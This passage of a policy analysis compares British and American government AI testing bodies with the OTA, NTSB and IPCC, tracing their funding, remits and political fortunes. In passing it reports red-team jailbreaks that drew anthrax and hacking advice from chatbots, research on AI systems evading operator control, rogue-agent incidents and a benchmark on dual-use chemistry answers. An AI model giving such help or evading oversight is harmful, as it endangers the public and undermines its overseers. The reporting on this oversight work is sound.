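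Downs's cycle explains much less, since technology assessment had never been a popular cause that the public could tire of. But what happened next does match the pattern that Peters and Hogwood found, because the function returned in another agency after a gap of several years. Congress began asking GAO for technology assessments in 2001, and GAO had produced 16 by 2019, when it created a dedicated office and planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

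Congress never repealed the law that established the OTA. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it. An office can therefore have statutory footing, meaning that its existence or duties are written into law, and still have no employees.

The OTA differed from AI institutes in two important ways. It was forbidden to operate laboratories and mainly compiled outside experts' knowledge, which made it plausible to accuse it of duplicating others' work. An institute that uses classified knowledge to test unreleased models is harder to replace, although one that only writes guidance is about as vulnerable as the OTA was. The OTA had an advantage in getting information, because the law required federal agencies to provide what it asked for, whereas most AI institutes rely on the voluntary cooperation of the companies they examine.

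### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB, which began work in 1967, cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. By 2009 it had issued nearly 13,000, and recipients had carried out more than four in five to its satisfaction, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates vary so little that they are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. The board also decides for itself whether a response is satisfactory, and a simple count gives a minor change to a manual the same weight as new equipment for every airliner. The count also includes changes that companies would have made anyway. Even allowing for these problems, the record is strong for a body that can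 only recommend.

The board's influence comes partly from law. Congress charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, so it does not need an airline's invitation. Congress also separated it completely from the regulators so that it could criticise them. The board follows each recommendation until it can close it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page. Agencies can refuse a recommendation, but the board's annual report to Congress lists the ones that the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard failed to act on acceptably.

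A disaster can also help a body without legal powers influence decisions. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The timing makes it easy to believe that the recommendations caused his decision.

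The board had a harder time with its other recommendations. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports that Homendy lobbied in public because a House bill fell short of the board's recommendations. The bill called for the aviation regulator to write rules for "the best locator technology" instead of requiring a specific system that shows pilots the traffic around them, and it exempted some business jets and small aircraft. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation, similarly found that aviation recommendations had stalled for years because of cost and competing priorities. The board can get a quick decision while a crash is in the news, but it still needs a regulator or legislature to require expensive changes across a whole industry.

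Air crashes do not meet Downs's third condition, because they are dramatic and each new one renews attention. They are also the kind of shock that, according to Haas, leads officials to consult experts. Crash investigators can usually identify a definite cause. In 2025, for example, the board determined that an Alaska Airlines plane had lost a door plug in flight because the plane had been delivered without four critical bolts.

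An AI institute tests for dangers before any harm occurs. When it warns about a weapon nobody has built, it has no physical evidence comparable to an aircraft's missing bolts, and a developer that disagrees can call the danger speculative. Many countries also have no AI equivalent of the aviation regulator to receive the institute's recommendations. An institute could start investigating AI accidents as the board investigates crashes, and its findings would probably be harder to dismiss. But the board's method relies on learning from one crash to prevent the next, so it offers little protection against harm too severe for a society to suffer even once.

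### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research on the climate, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This procedure is the main source of its influence, because a government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily reject the science at the next negotiation. Countries with opposed interests can then at least argue from the same text. The panel has existed since 1988, through several rises and falls in public concern about the climate, which fits Haas's theory better than a simple account of fading attention. It has more clearly succeeded in establishing shared facts than in getting governments to reduce emissions.

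The same procedure lets governments weaken the text. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants saw the appeal of an IPCC-style panel for AI, which would combine several independent risk models into one assessment. But they noted that consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk, and that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. The second point is weaker evidence of political interference than it sounds, since a consensus estimate will normally fall below the top of the range. The concern about pressure is better founded, and the participants expected AI developers to have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their own systems.

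The nearest equivalent to the IPCC in AI policy is Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report, not an institute. Climate scientists work largely from measurements and models that other scientists can examine, while an institute's most valuable evidence comes from private products and may have to stay confidential. The timescales differ even more. The IPCC can spend years on a major assessment because its main conclusions remain relevant for years. An institute's findings about an unreleased model are most useful in the few weeks before release, which is far too short a time for dozens of governments to agree on the wording.

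## How did the British institute keep its money and standing, and what happened to its remit?

The UK institute has survived two changes of prime minister, including one change of governing party, whereas the US Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding when control of Congress changed. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created the UK institute, and his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have both committed more money to it. But since February 2025 ministers have presented its work as a matter of national security and have stopped including bias and unequal outcomes when they describe it.

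### From the science ministry to the Cabinet Office

For most of its existence, the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham broke up the department in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI.

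Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, in a new office that serves him and the cabinet, to run the government's AI strategy and find opportunities for growth. It is a different body from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet.

These changes brought the institute closer to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. In September Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), which gives the institute's testers direct contact with Burnham's staff. In November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter is weaker evidence of access than Leung's appointment, since anyone can publish one.

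The institute also shares a department with the officials who promote AI across the civil service, and they may not welcome a finding that a widely used model is unsafe. The science ministry had the same mix of duties, so the conflict isn't new.

Some of the people who know the institute best disliked the upheaval. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Hogarth's warning matters because the institute depends mainly on its staff, who could work elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, counted roughly 100 employees, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology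 companies. The head of its red team had turned down San Francisco to work there. In October Narayan put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred", so there was no obvious exodus in the first three months after the move.

The institute now also works more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British computer networks. The two are working out how government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

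This work could give the institute evidence from real failures, which it has lacked, as well as from tests. But the institute may not get the main role, because the October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If that unit is separate from the institute, it will be Britain's nearest equivalent to an air-crash investigator, and the institute will remain mainly a tester.

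Funding and attention from British ministers have not guaranteed the institute access to models, because most of the companies it needs are American. In September 2026 President Trump asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American testing was complete, as Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest models again, after what the Cabinet Office described as work with developers and the US government.

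### The money

| Announced | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the original taskforce | Start-up funding | – |
| June 2025 | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million | Not stated in the announcement | Unknown |

The £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build up the AI industry and spread the technology through the economy. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covered four financial years, which implies an average of £60 million a year for the institute. Mint put the annual budget at about £66 million. The figures could both be right if spending varies from year to year or if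 the institute has other funding.

The Indian Express reported that the institute had received a total of £360 million in government money by May 2026. Subtracting the £240 million leaves £120 million, so its earlier funding was probably a little more than the original £100 million. According to Mint, the institute is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, while the US centre gets about $10 million a year.

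The government has not published a yearly figure for the newest funding, so it is unclear how much the institute's budget will grow. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised an "additional £120 million investment" without saying how many years it would cover, although it specified three years for a grant to another body, the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027, it adds £40 million a year and takes the average budget to about £100 million. If it is all for a single year, the budget would triple and then fall back.

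Even so, public finances were under pressure in 2026. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) forecast that debt interest would cost an average of £14 billion a year more than expected in the spring. Downs's theory predicts that the institute would survive but be underfunded, yet its budget was secure even in 2025, when the Paris summit had turned to investment and the public was less alarmed than it is now. The 2026 increase fits the theory better, because Downs expected concern to revive occasionally. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, linked the money to growing worry about security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

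### What changed with the name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended without Britain signing its declaration. Because of the timing, critics saw the new name as a gesture to Washington. The name also fitted Downing Street's stated reason for not signing.

The table compares the remit in the 2023 founding paper with ministers' statements and the institute's own material since the renaming.

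| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Included | Kept, with new funds for research |
| Manipulation and damage to democracy | Part of "societal impacts", one of four evaluation priorities | Partly kept, as "human influence" |
| Bias, unequal outcomes | Part of "societal impacts" | Dropped |
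| Criminal misuse | Not a priority of its own | Added |
| Technical standards | Left mainly to a separate hub | Added in October 2026 |
| Incidents with AI agents | Not included | Added in October 2026 |

Baroness Lloyd gave the clearest official list of the new priorities in October 2025, when she answered a question in the House of Lords about UK AISI. She named cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems. Each is something a hostile person could do with AI or a system could do without permission. Her list does not include harms that a model causes while working as its developer intended, such as giving worse advice to one group of people than to another.

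In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Mando Rachovitsa, a lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material, and "public accountability" with a phrase about keeping the public safe and secure. It had also dropped references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. Rachovitsa added that the technology secretary had questioned whether the institute's staff should be assessing bias, discrimination or freedom of expression at all, which suggests that the new wording was more than an editorial change.

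The institute's general purpose changed much less. In 2023 the UK government gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A ministerial answer from July 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), still says that ministers set it up to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The AI Security Institute also still used the word "safe" in October 2026, when its home page said that governments have a critical role in making AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

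The new role in technical standards could matter more than the new name. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised the institute a significant part in shaping a common understanding of standards and said ministers would publish a first view of the priorities that afternoon. HM Treasury listed standards among the purposes of the £120 million. Testing gives a developer information about one model, and that information is out of date within months. Because a standard can outlast the model and reach companies the institute never tests, setting standards is one of the few ways a body without legal powers can affect a whole industry.

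### Security as a condition of growth

The October 2026 Budget justified spending on AI security on economic grounds. In a passage quoted by Professional Security, it said AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure". A few days earlier, HM Treasury had argued that infrastructure, public services and businesses must be able to withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It said managing those threats gives investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourages firms to adopt AI.

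Ministers had been making this argument for 20 months. In his February 2025 statement to Parliament on UK AISI, Kyle said that the prosperity AI would bring was possible only if Britain could mitigate the risks. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers researchers grants of up to £200,000, was justified in a similar way. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists aims ranging from protecting critical systems to public confidence and greater adoption. The government still makes the argument under a new prime minister and a new chancellor, although the ministry that first made it no longer exists.

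This argument appeals to an institute whose government wants growth. Growth from AI depends on people using it, and they will use it less if they don't trust it or if attackers keep turning it against them. Testing finds weaknesses before attackers do, so spending on it supports growth, and the institute no longer has to compete with the growth agenda for attention.

The word "only" is the weak point. According to the Treasury's own announcement, hospitals already use AI to help analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, and suspected cases of lung cancer found within 24 hours have risen by 11.5%. Those benefits came before any of the new security money. Insecurity is also not the only thing holding firms back. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, cites the group's own polling from March 2026, in which firms of every size named high upfront costs among the main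 barriers to adopting AI.

A more modest version of the argument is convincing. Even if growth is possible without security, a serious attack could wipe out gains that firms and public services have already made. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that 32 British government services went offline for a time in October 2026 while officials hurried to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Researchers had used OpenAI's technology to discover the flaws.

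The package shows what the government bought with this argument. The figures are techUK's.

| Purpose | Total | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Security | £415 million | Biosecurity £165 million; the institute £120 million; a centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities £70 million; a National Cyber Shield £60 million |
| British AI companies | £140 million | Public contracts for research and development £80 million; investment in companies £60 million |
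| Growth and adoption | £128 million | A fund for AI projects across government £60 million; local partnerships £30 million; the AI Economics Institute £23 million; a prize for useful inventions £15 million |

The Budget also included up to £20 million for a chip-design academy. The institute alone received almost as much as the whole growth section, so it did not lose out to economic opportunity in this Budget. In 2025, by contrast, its £240 million was 12% of the funding in the plan for AI, and the government also promised up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies.

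More than two-thirds of the security money went outside the institute, mostly to defences such as detecting pathogens and finding holes in software. This follows from the argument for resilience, since a government can help Britain withstand AI-enabled attacks by paying for better defences, without requiring changes to the models. In October Narayan urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no power to enforce this.

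The growth argument may also affect which findings ministers want to hear, because a test that reassures buyers helps adoption and a finding that a popular model is unsafe slows it, at least for a while. Ministers can also cite the institute to defend a policy it had no part in. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, rejected calls to pause AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* reports that in the same speech she cited the institute as an example of government moving quickly. This shows that the institute has standing, but not that its evidence changed her decision.

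### The dispute over the security framing

People who defend the security framing argue that officials can justify a security body to ministers of any party, because every government says that protecting the country comes first. John Healey, the chancellor, described national security as a government's first duty in the Budget that gave the institute its £120 million. The timing seems to support them, since the institute received both of its large sums after its name changed.

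But the name change can't explain all of the funding. Sunak's government provided the first £100 million while it was still talking about safety. The US centre also dropped "safety" from its name, and its budget is a small fraction of the British one. The 2026 money followed several frightening incidents, and techUK had asked for it in its Budget submission. The framing probably made the money easier to justify, and it may have protected the institute in 2025, when other governments were losing interest. It is impossible to know how much the institute would have received if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

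A better argument for the framing is that it keeps the staff focused on the gravest risks, since about a hundred experts cannot study everything. An engineered pathogen, or a system that escapes human control, could kill far more people than a biased answer. University researchers can study bias in any model they can buy, but they lack the classified knowledge that some weapons tests need.

Rachovitsa replies that governments are ignoring harms already supported by evidence. She adds that a risk remains speculative until somebody researches it, so a government that stops looking can keep calling it unproven. Ministers answer that they deal with social harms in other ways. In his October speech, Narayan pointed to the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and to a planned social media ban for under-16s. He also said he was working closely with the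 culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, on new harms.

That answer works for harms that everyone can see, such as fake intimate images, which Parliament could recognise as harmful without laboratory tests. It works badly when a model gives slightly worse medical or career advice to some groups, because no single user would notice and finding the pattern takes thousands of comparisons. University researchers can run those comparisons after release, but the institute could run them beforehand, while the developer can still easily change the model.

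Much of the UK institute's recent work is still safety work by Rachovitsa's own definition, so she goes too far when she writes that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks". She defines AI security as protecting systems from outside threats and malicious actors, and AI safety as covering the whole range of risks, intended or not. That range includes a system evading its operators' control, even if no attacker is involved. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was studying both the abilities that would let a system do this and its tendency to act against its instructions. The same answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems follow human goals.

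She also expected the new research agenda to leave little room for work on human influence, but part of the old "societal impacts" priority survived. The institute has published large-scale experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, and gave the study a prominent place on its home page. In October 2026, its list of vacancies included an engineering lead for a team called Human Influence. Persuasion is a good test of her prediction because a chatbot that changes people's political opinions is a problem for democracy even when nobody is breaking the law.

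On bias, though, the evidence supports her. The other piece of research on the home page measured how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The lag had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. The eight vacancies covered subjects such as chemical and biological risks, cyber and autonomous systems, alignment and red-teaming, but none was for work on discrimination or unequal outcomes. A team that isn't hiring would not appear on such a list, but these subjects are also missing from the featured research and Baroness Lloyd's answer.

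Critics also fear that a security body will find it easier to keep secrets, because it can always say that publication would help an attacker, and sometimes that will be true. Yet the UK institute was already withholding its biology results in November 2024, three months before it changed its name, and the secrecy has continued since. In May 2026 its red team let a New York Times reporter watch as they got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax at home, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Secrecy is easy to defend while the developer is still fixing the fault, but the public has a stronger claim to know which product failed once the fault is fixed.

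The last complaint is that the institute has moved too close to the companies it tests. It has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind, and the industry's trade body lobbied for its budget. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory, which the Treasury funded alongside the institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Defenders answer that an institute without powers has to get on with developers, and that good relations have brought results. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

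The institute's public findings have not become milder, as they should have if closeness to the companies had made it lenient. It reported major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini, and The Indian Express reported that its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The companies' influence is more likely to show in the choice of subjects. A developer gains much more from a government test for biological weapons, which its own staff could not fully reproduce, than from one for bias, which it can run itself and whose results it would rather keep out of the newspapers. As long as developers can refuse, the institute has a reason to concentrate on the tests they want, which are mostly about security.

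## Why was the American centre sidelined while concern about AI grew?

Alarm about AI in 2026 brought Britain's institute more money and closer ties to the prime minister. In Washington, the same alarm drew more powerful officials into model testing, which left the US centre with little influence. The centre continued to test frontier models, but within a few months it lost two directors, reportedly had to stop publishing its assessments, and had little say when the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models.

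### Three names

The institute's original name came from the Biden White House, which declared in a 2023 executive order that AI "must be safe and secure" and called for standardised evaluations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), President Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office in January 2025. He did not close the institute.

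Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute never had the power to censor or regulate anyone.

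The centre got its third name after Trump signed an order on the term "Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. In the order, quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that frontier systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The next day NIST updated its topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, and by October the centre had its new name. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so only the June 2025 change altered the centre's job.

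| Task | First institute, from 2023 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Included | Kept, for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Included | Kept |
| Standards | Help to develop them | Kept as voluntary standards, with US "dominance" of international ones as a goal |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Not listed |
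| Foreign AI systems | Not in the founding announcement | Assess their capabilities, spread, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Foreign regulation | Not in the founding announcement | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" |

Observers of the institute disagreed about how much this mattered. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Serena Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that the centre had dropped its duty to work with academics and civil society and would now serve industry. MacKenzie was right about testing, since the agreements and the main subjects survived, but Oduro was right about whom the centre serves. Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact"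 in government, and his list does not mention civil society.

She went too far in declaring that the government was no longer interested in collaboration. NIST has since reported joint work by the centre and the UK institute. NIST also kept the large consortium of outside organisations it set up alongside the first institute, but removed "safety" from its name too. ExecutiveGov reports that the consortium now focuses on measurement, adoption and innovation. One of its six task groups still has "bias" in its title, and will work with an intelligence research agency to make language models usable for intelligence analysis.

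The instruction on foreign regulation creates a more serious problem for a testing body. If the centre found that an American model was dangerous, foreign governments could use the finding to argue for the rules the centre is supposed to resist. Those governments also have a reason to ask whether the centre's technical advice is really trade policy. The instruction gives the centre an interest in what its tests find, although it does not stop the centre from testing honestly.

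### The events of 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April and was out after four days. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House acted when it realised where Burns had worked.

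His replacement, Chris Fall, was a much safer choice politically. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department said he brought the scientific leadership needed to evaluate frontier models.

In May the department took down a web page about the centre's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while keeping his main job.

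Four months later the centre still had no permanent head. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* said in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name.

Some of these events are on the record, but most of the explanations for them are not.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources or unexplained |
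|---|---|---|
| Burns leaves, April | He left within days of starting | The White House forced him out because of Anthropic |
| Agreements page removed, May | The page disappeared | White House officials ordered the removal |
| Publication halt, June | Congress began asking about it in August | Cairncross and others gave the instruction |
| Fall resigns, July | The Commerce Department confirmed it and named Raman | No reason given |
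| Informal reporting, autumn | The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre | Two former officials described the arrangement |

The evidence for the halt is fairly good. The Journal and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both reported it, and the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross in her statement to the Journal but did not deny the halt. The informal reporting depends on two former government employees, although the Associated Press says both knew about ongoing conversations.

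### What the centre still published

On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was probably the most capable of its kind at release, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Either the halt had ended by July or it did not cover Chinese models. Publishing a report on a Chinese model carries less political risk, because no American developer has to answer for the result.

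Under its newest name, the centre has issued advice on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. The administration had asked for some of this work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, quotes the president's AI Action Plan, which calls for NIST and the centre to help include AI in the government's incident response procedures. The centre also has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. This could give it some practical influence, because companies have a commercial reason to fix problems that a large customer's tester objects to.

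The most substantial new work was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. Scale AI, which builds testing systems, published it in October through its partnership with the centre. Experts wrote its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one.

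Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what the researchers had expected. These results identify a specific fault in developers' safeguards. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

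But the benchmark is weak evidence of the centre's position in 2026. The centre and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, before Lutnick's changes, and Scale presented the results. Congress had asked instead about the centre's own reports on how safely particular systems perform.

### Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the government limited access to citizens, so the effect went beyond foreigners. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Lutnick then lifted them, saying the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

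The Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to, formally made the decision, but according to Transformer it came out of a struggle between people with influence over the president. They included David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently mattered less. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions. The list included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and three White House aides, but nobody from the centre.

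The centre had relevant evidence. It seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. On the Monday after the first discussions, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials about restoring access. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to settle, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, argued for terms easier on industry.

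Transformer concludes that the tests mattered little because nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to the testers. It also notes that Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern. The administration delayed that model and then approved it, again with little involvement from the centre.

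That account is convincing about who decided, but less so about what they knew. The centre's results are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the order. An alarming result may have helped the officials who wanted restrictions, and Fall's meetings may have produced the changes that Lutnick accepted. The system cards are imperfect evidence too, because developers choose what goes into them and may have to leave out findings that the government considers sensitive. Still, if the tests had been decisive, the administration would probably have wanted the centre at the first discussions, not just on the following Monday.

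Haas's theory predicts that officials turn to experts when a shock leaves them uncertain. These officials did turn to Fall, but mainly for technical help with a deal that others were negotiating.

### The order, the framework and the Force

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, shortly before the restrictions. It gave the lead on testing frontier models for cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

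The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and similar organisations can strengthen their defences early. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

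The order does not name the centre. It requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, on the process as a whole, but does not list Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. The order also uses the word "classified", whereas Lutnick's 2025 list put the centre in charge of *unclassified* evaluations. The administration could therefore move the most sensitive cyber tests elsewhere without changing the centre's official tasks. The order covers only cyber capabilities and does not affect the centre's work on biological and chemical weapons.

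A White House official said the agencies finished the AI testing framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in November the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key papers (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Transformer passed on reports, while officials were still writing the framework, that the centre would have a "crucial" role in it, but outsiders cannot check this because the text is secret.

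Other new arrangements also left out the centre. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. Its named participants include the Commerce Department but not the centre. In September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, the heads of large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a board committee to oversee them and an independent outside auditor. None of the accord's four commitments mentions a government tester. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluations or hire someone to do them.

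On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate AI work across the government. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Trump's post, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) prints in full, does not mention the Commerce Department, NIST or the centre. But the Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, which the centre's web page still describes as the centre's role.

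The national cyber director's office had already begun to take over part of that role. It made the September request to hold new models back from British testers, according to a Politico story relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*. Anthropic did not give the British testers Mythos 5.1. Yet it is the US centre that has a memorandum of understanding with the UK institute on sharing research and testing.

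### How much money the centre has

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because some include a loan. The Associated Press gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The centre receives the loan over two years, which brings its 2026 budget to roughly $15 million.

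The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer says the British body has almost six times as much. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff. The loan helps for now, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent experts because it is temporary.

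### Why it happened

Lack of money explains much of the gap in output between the American and British testers, but not why officials told the centre to stop publishing work it had already paid for, or why they left it out of meetings. Nor did the centre lack expertise. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models, among the best in Washington.

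Weak legal protection made the American centre easy to sideline, because the White House could remove a director and halt publication without asking Congress. Members of Congress have since drafted bills to give the centre a firmer legal basis. But its lack of legal duties and powers can't be the whole explanation either, because the UK institute has no regulatory powers and still appears to influence other parts of its government.

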